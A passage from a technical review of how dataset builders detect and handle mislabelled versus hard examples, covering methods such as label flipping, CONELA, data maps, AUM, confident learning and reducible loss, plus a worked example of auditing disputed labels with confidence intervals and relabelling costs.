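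| Dropped | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Flipped | 83.0 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, flipping gained 4 points more than dropping. Without it, flipping was slightly worse than dropping in seven of nine comparisons. Flipping also keeps more training data, which could explain some of the 4 points. But extra data alone was not enough in another experiment, where adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

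RLTHF and Skywork treat disputes differently largely because their reward models were trained on different labels. RLTHF's first reward model was trained only on GPT-4o's labels. It can find labels that don't fit the rest, but it provides no independent evidence of which reply people prefer. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without human labels, accuracy rose by less than a point. New information comes mainly from human labels, so RLTHF has people label disputed examples and flips only the most extreme disputed labels.

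Skywork put its human effort into the verified pairs first. Its reward models learned from these pairs before they checked the other labels, so their disagreement with a label was strong evidence of an error. Flipping labels was also cheaper than having people judge the 14 million discarded pairs, which would cost $7 million at 50 cents per label, the price Liu and colleagues use in an example budget.

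The recorded labels also differed, because the Skywork researchers had put all the pairs originally labelled by people into the first stage. The labels overruled in the second stage therefore came mostly from other models or automatic rules, so the 92% agreement doesn't show that a builder can safely flip human labels.

### Dropping disputed examples

Some researchers drop the most difficult examples instead. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested this on preference pairs with four language models and two datasets. The same pairs tended to be hard to learn in every training run, and the hardest ones made the models worse. Dropping them raised win rates by 9% to 16% compared with DPO on all the pairs. The paper attributes this to the pairs exceeding the models' capacity and reports that more capable models could benefit from harder ones. Wrong labels are also hard to learn,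 so removing them may account for some of the gain.

A dataset builder with several human votes per example can be more selective. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) did this for offensive posts with a method called CONELA, described in *Analyzing Offensive Language Dataset Insights from Training Dynamics and Human Agreement Level*. CONELA sorts posts into easy, hard and ambiguous ones by the probability a model gives the recorded label during training and how much that probability varies. It then drops easy and hard posts if their annotators disagreed. It keeps hard posts with unanimous labels, which are the most likely to be both correctly labelled and useful.

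Kim and colleagues trained BERT on SBIC, a collection of social media posts, and tested it on five datasets. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. In the table, "disputed" means the annotators disagreed with one another.

| Posts dropped | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1 |
| Disputed easy posts | 75.1 |
| Disputed ambiguous posts | 76.0 |
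| Disputed hard posts | 77.6 |
| Disputed easy and hard posts (CONELA) | 78.4 |
| All disputed posts | 77.4 |
| Disputed hard and ambiguous posts | 75.4 |

Most of the gain came from dropping the disputed hard posts. This fits the idea that an example is poor training data when its label differs from both the model's prediction and some annotators' labels. The last row is harder to explain. Dropping either the disputed hard posts or the disputed ambiguous posts helped, but dropping both gave almost no gain.

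CONELA removed a fifth of the training set, but Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the same number of posts is removed at random. That comparison would show how much the choice of posts mattered. About 40% of the total gain came from one of the five test sets, where the score rose from 83.6 to 90.4.

### Weighting labels by the chance that they are wrong

A builder doesn't have to choose one treatment for every disputed example. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability ε that each recorded preference is the wrong way round. In the training formula, they replace p with

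(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. As ε rises towards one half, the pair's influence shrinks to zero, as if it had been dropped. Above one half, the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction, as if the builder had flipped the label. The reduction in influence is greatest for the most disputed pairs. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.03, the pair's influence is 0.97 in ordinary training, 0.34 if ε is 0.05, and about 0.05 if ε is 0.25.

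The method learns ε while it trains the language model. It can use the lengths of the two replies, how predictable they are to the model, and the margin between them. The researchers tested it by flipping labels in UltraFeedback, a collection of replies scored by a language model. With 40% of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. With 20% flipped, the figures were 78.8% and 73.9%.

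These results probably overstate how well the method would handle real mistakes, because the artificial flips followed a formula based on the same kinds of features the method uses to find them. Human errors may have little to do with the length or predictability of a reply. When a smaller model was trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, almost the same as the 67.0% with ordinary DPO.

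## Tests of methods for telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

To remove wrong labels and keep hard examples, dataset builders need a way to tell them apart. Most of the tested methods use a model's behaviour while it learns the examples. Others use the reasons annotators give or the answers of additional models. The usual measures are again precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that are flagged).

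### Watching a model learn

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a model for E passes through the data and measured the probability pₑ that it gave to each example's recorded label after each pass e. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, (1/E) Σ pₑ, and its variability is their standard deviation. A data map plots confidence against variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy for the model. If both are low, the model never learns the example, and the researchers suspected that many such examples were mislabelled.

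Dataset Cartography tested whether a model's confidence in the recorded labels can identify wrong ones. The researchers first flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated the flipped labels from the others perfectly. They then applied the classifier to the original labels in WinoGrande and SNLI, and two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the recorded answers. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. About a third of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and a quarter in SNLI therefore had sound labels.

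The same figures imply low recall. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. If 4% of the rest were mislabelled or ambiguous, it missed about 19,000 such examples and caught little more than a third of the total. In WinoGrande it flagged 31 of 40,000 examples, while the 13% figure implies that it missed about 5,000. These estimates are rough because the relabelled samples were small. The paper also describes sampling 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which is inconsistent with its count of 31 for WinoGrande.

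Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, used the model's raw scores, before they become probabilities. Let z(y) be the score of the recorded label and z(c) the score of another label. The area under the margin averages the gap between the recorded label and its strongest rival over T passes:

AUM = (1/T) Σ [z(y) − max z(c)]

If someone has labelled a picture of a bird "dog", the other bird pictures push the model towards "bird", so the average gap (the AUM) is small or negative. To find a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues gave some randomly chosen examples the label of an invented extra class, so those labels were all wrong. They set the cut-off at the AUM below which 99% of these examples fell, and flagged every other example at or below it.

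The method worked well on random errors. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were random mistakes, removing the flagged pictures cut a model's error rate from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a model trained only on correct labels. It did much worse when all the mislabelled pictures in a class had the same wrong label. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, removing the flagged pictures only cut the error rate from 43.7% to 41.3%. A model trained on many birds labelled "dog" learns to give "dog" a fairly high score for birds, so the mislabelled birds look less suspicious than the decoys. Pleiss and colleagues consider such extreme noise uncommon, but annotators who misread the rules in the same way make this kind of mistake.

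AUM flagged less than 3% of the labels on ImageNet's training photographs. Pleiss and colleagues found this unsurprising because people had annotated the collection carefully. But about 12% of the labels on ImageNet's validation photographs were wrong, according to a later relabelling. If the training labels are about as bad, AUM caught at most a quarter of the errors.

In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set a separate threshold for each class. The threshold is the average probability that a model gives the class on examples labelled with it, when the model was not trained on those examples. If the average for "toxic" is 0.7, a message labelled "not toxic" is suspect when the model gives "toxic" a probability of at least 0.7. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally overconfident or underconfident about a class. Counting the suspect examples for each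 pair of classes also gives an estimate of which classes annotators confuse and how often.

The paper reports label problems in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and other collections. On CIFAR-10, however, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match the ones people recognised.

### Subtracting the loss of a second model

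Hard examples and wrong labels both have a high loss (−ln p, the quantity that training minimises). Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to separate them using a second model, trained on data held out from the main training set:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model

*Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), an earlier workshop version, describes the procedure. The builder trains the held-out model once and stores its loss on every training example. At each training step, the current model computes its loss on a large random batch and is updated only on the examples with the greatest reducible loss.

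For each of the three messages in the table, the current model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05. All three have a loss of 3.00 and a missing-probability score of 0.95.

| Message | Held-out model's probability for the recorded label | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct label, follows a pattern found in other messages | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| B: wrong label | 0.04 | 3.22 | −0.22 |
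| C: correct label, hard for both models | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.18 |

The method selects A but not B, although ranking by loss could not separate them. The held-out model learned A's pattern from other examples, so the current model can learn it too, whereas nothing in the held-out data supports B's label.

This approach is limited for collecting hard examples because the held-out model can't predict C's label either, so C looks almost the same as B. The method favours examples that the current model could learn but hasn't yet. That makes sense for training, but a test builder wants examples like C, which even good models get wrong. A larger held-out set might help, since *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that it makes the estimate more accurate. It would not help with a mistake that annotators make repeatedly, because the held-out model would learn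 the mistake and give the wrong label a low loss.

### Real mistakes are harder to find than random ones

Artificial errors make detection methods look better than they are. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) showed this in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* by putting mistakes that people had made into existing datasets. They replaced some of the final labels in SNLI and TweetNLP (tweets with each word labelled by part of speech) with labels from annotators who had disagreed. They then ranked the examples by the loss of a model that had not been trained on them.

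Randomly flipped labels had high losses, clearly separate from those of correct labels. Human mistakes had a much wider range of losses, and many overlapped with those of correct labels. The same was true of naturally occurring errors in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Human mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn to repeat them. In TweetNLP, a model's true accuracy stayed high as random flips increased but fell steadily as human mistakes increased.

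The table shows the results of checking as many top-ranked labels as the dataset has errors, which makes precision and recall equal. The last column gives the recall from checking twice as many. Recon is a set of legal documents on which experts had corrected non-experts' labels.

| Dataset | Confident learning | Loss of one pretrained model | Average of three pretrained models | Average of three, twice as many checked |
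|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 5% human mistakes | 18% | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| TweetNLP, 5% human mistakes | 36% | 65% | 66% | 88% |
| TweetNLP, crowd labels (20% wrong) | 44% | 47% | 48% | 65% |
| Recon | 31% | 46% | 38% | 69% |

In SNLI, a builder who checked the 5% of examples with the highest loss would find nearly half of the wrong labels, but slightly more than half of the labels checked would be right. Loss is therefore a good way to decide which examples to check first, but not a reliable enough reason to delete them without checking.

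The quality of the model seems to matter more than the formula applied to its probabilities. Adding confident learning to the three pretrained models barely changed their results. The table doesn't show that confident learning is a bad method, because Chong and colleagues applied it to weaker models.

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared four methods for finding wrong labels in DynaSent. The researchers labelled each of 10,000 sentences with one randomly chosen vote from its annotators, then used each method to pick the 1,000 most suspicious labels. They counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority vote. Precision was 60.4% for AUM, 56.8% for loss, 46.6% for distance from the typical example of the class, and 19.0% for data maps.

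The 19% result for data maps may not be a fair measure of the method. Data maps and AUM use similar information, but their selections overlapped by only 0.001, on a scale where identical selections score 1. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.05. An error in how the ranking was run could explain the low overlap.

### Low confidence and differences of opinion

A vote that differs from the majority may also be a reasonable minority view. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, objected for this reason to treating low confidence as a sign of a wrong label. On three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, they trained a model on a single combined label per post and computed its confidence as in a data map. Although the model had never seen the individual annotators' votes, its confidence was lower on posts where they disagreed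 more, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45.

Anand and colleagues then trained a second model to predict each annotator's label separately. On posts where the first model had low confidence, the second was more confident about minority votes than majority votes. They take this as evidence that the second model had learned from views that are lost when the labels are combined. However, they selected posts where the first model gave the combined label a probability below 0.5. With two possible labels, the first model already gave the other label a higher probability, so another model trained on similar data would be likely to do the same.

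The correlations are better evidence. They show that low confidence partly reflects disagreement among people, but they are too weak for disagreement to be the only cause. The training-based scores all use only the label, so they cannot distinguish disputed votes that were considered judgements from those that were slips.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences from MNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

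The researchers counted a label on a pair as an error if none of the annotators who chose it approved their own reason for it in the second round. If at least one did, the label was valid. A pair can therefore have several valid labels and also an error.

One pair starts with a statement that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, followed by the sentence "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but rejected that reason in the second round. The text gives only the lowest likely price, so a preprint could still cost $5. Two colleagues still accepted the reason, so the label would have passed a majority vote of the other annotators, although it is an error under the paper's definition.

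After the second round, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) counted as errors. Removing them left an average of 1.5 valid labels per pair, so some pairs still had more than one right answer. The repeated judgements also show whether annotators are consistent with themselves, so Chew and colleagues used this dataset to separate the sources of annotation error.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different methods could find the 129 errors. The table shows the results for the 100 most suspicious labels in each ranking.

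| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| Data maps, average confidence | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the reasons | 21.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4, shown the reasons | 46.0% | 35.9% |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35.0% | 27.3% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| Approvals from the other annotators | 47.0% | 36.7% |

GPT-4 did almost as well on this measure as people judging one another's reasons, although the people's ranking was clearly better over the whole list. Even the best method's top 100 left out more than 60% of the errors. The comparison put data maps at a disadvantage, because they used a small model trained on only these 500 pairs, without the reasons. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

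Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined two methods, ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them and using data maps to break ties. Average precision, which summarises the whole ranking, was 50.4%, compared with 40.8% for the votes alone and 46.5% for the other annotators' approvals. Even a weak training signal can therefore add useful information to several human votes.

### Asking other models

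Nahum and colleagues used four language models, with four prompts each, to judge whether a text was consistent with a source, and averaged the resulting probabilities. When the combined answer differed from the recorded label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either answer. They did this on 160 examples sampled from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Disputed by the models | Recorded label wrong | Share of disputes with a wrong label |
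|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The recorded label was wrong in slightly under half of all disputes. Among disputes where the models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, the recorded label was wrong in more than two thirds, which is consistent with the probability argument.

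These judgements were difficult even for experts. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the examples they relabelled, and on 93% after discussion. Untrained crowd workers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.07), so they would have been poor judges of the disputes.

Among nine models, correcting the labels moved GPT-4 from third to first and a small fine-tuned model from second to eighth. But GPT-4 was one of the four models used to choose which labels to re-examine, so the corrections were more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

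Disagreements between two model labellers can explain far fewer failures. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small classifier for tasks such as sending support tickets to the right department. One language model had written 1,065 test items and their labels, and a model from another family relabelled them. The two models disagreed on 37 items, or 3.5%.

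The classifier failed on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the rest. On average, 15 of its 140 mistakes (11%) were on disputed items, so keeping only the items it failed on would have roughly tripled the share of disputed labels. The other 89% of its mistakes were on items where both labellers agreed, so those items are better candidates for hard examples.

Nobody judged which side was right in the 37 disputes, so they can't be counted as 37 wrong labels. The comparison would also miss any mistakes both models made. The writing model had already dropped every item it answered differently on a second, blind attempt, which removed many errors before the comparison. Khan and Misri stress that their results are not evidence about human labels.

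Agreement between models misses errors in human-labelled data too. Twelve models unanimously rejected only 40% of the MMLU answer keys known to be wrong, and two model judges missed nearly all the errors that a volunteer found in ImageNet-A.

Disagreement among models can be used to choose which examples experts review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* had six models use an early version of the instructions to label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. It scored each utterance by the entropy of the models' votes, divided by log₂ 6 so that the score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. An even split between two labels scores only 0.39, so when there are many possible labels, the highest-scoring utterances are those to which the models gave several different labels.

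Experts labelled some of the high-scoring utterances and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the instructions. Models following the new instructions matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that two experts had revised over six months. When experts instead answered questions about the disagreements, the best result was 60.5%.

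These results support asking experts to decide particular cases and give reasons. They don't show how much the choice of cases contributed, because the two sets of instructions were also written differently.

### Auditing a sample of disputes

A builder can estimate the share of wrong labels among the disputed examples without relying on any of these methods. Suppose the games company has kept the 1,000 chat messages with the highest disagreement scores out of its 10,000. It draws 200 of these at random, because the top 200 would probably overstate the share of wrong labels. It also draws 100 at random from the 9,000 it did not keep, and shuffles all 300 together.

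Two annotators label the messages separately, using the original written rule, and give a one-sentence reason for each label. They see neither the moderator's label nor the model's. They can mark a message as ambiguous if the rule supports both labels, and they discuss the messages on which they differ. The company compares their answers with the moderator's only after this discussion.

Of the 200 disputed messages, suppose that 62 have a wrong label, 40 are ambiguous and 98 have the right label. The estimated share of wrong labels is 62/200, or 31%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a share p in a sample of n, is

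[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) runs from 25% to 38%, and the company should report that range along with the 31%. A sample of only 50 would have given an interval of roughly 20% to 45%.

The other 100 messages show how much selection concentrated errors. If three of them have a wrong label, the error rate in the whole pool is about 0.1 × 31% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.8%, so selection raised the error rate roughly fivefold. The fivefold estimate is much less certain than the 31%, because three errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate from 1% to 8.5%.

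The interval accounts for chance in which messages were sampled, but not for mistakes by the people who relabel them. Suppose, for simplicity, that every message has one right label and the new labels are correct 90% of the time. Some of the 62 apparent errors would then be messages whose original label was right, and the true share of wrong labels, w, would satisfy 0.31 = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), which gives about 26%.

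Careless relabelling can inflate the number of labels counted as wrong. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of 1,310 film reviews flagged by confident learning, because some crowd workers had spent unreasonably little time on the texts. With stricter controls, the share counted as errors fell from 55% to 41%. Both figures include reviews on which the workers could not agree. At least three of five workers chose the same new label for only 14% of the reviews.

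### What to do with the rest, and what it costs

The other 800 disputed messages probably contain about 250 wrong labels, but the audit doesn't show which ones. If the company kept all 800 labels, a perfect model would score below 70% on them. Flipping them all would make the labels less accurate, because more of them are right than wrong. Dropping the messages would throw away about 390 that were correctly labelled and that the model got wrong. For a test set, the company should have people relabel all 800 in the same way, and remove the ambiguous messages or record both answers.

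For training data, it might relabel only the most suspicious messages. It can use the audited sample to check whether this is sensible. Suppose 80 of the 200 messages had a score above 0.95, and 44 of those had wrong labels (55%), compared with 18 of the other 120 (15%). Relabelling the roughly 320 remaining messages with scores above 0.95 would correct about 176 of the 250 wrong labels, leaving about 70 among the other 480 messages.

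Chen and colleagues found some support for relabelling selectively. They compared three ways to use 12,000 annotations on sentiment data. Labelling 12,000 sentences once gave an average accuracy of 61.3%, and labelling 4,000 sentences three times gave 59.8%. Labelling 10,000 sentences once and adding two more labels to the 1,000 with the highest loss gave 62.0%. Results varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the gain over single labels may be due to chance.

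The time records from VariErr allow a rough estimate of what relabelling would cost. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 pairs, or 3.1 minutes per pair. At that speed, two annotators would need about 31 hours between them for the 300 messages in the audit, or roughly $940 at an assumed $30 an hour. Relabelling the remaining 800 disputed messages would take another 83 hours and cost about $2,500, while relabelling only the 320 most suspicious would cost about $1,000. Short chat messages may take less time than pairs of sentences. If the annotators returned later to judge the explanations, as in VariErr, each would spend about 1.8 more minutes per message.
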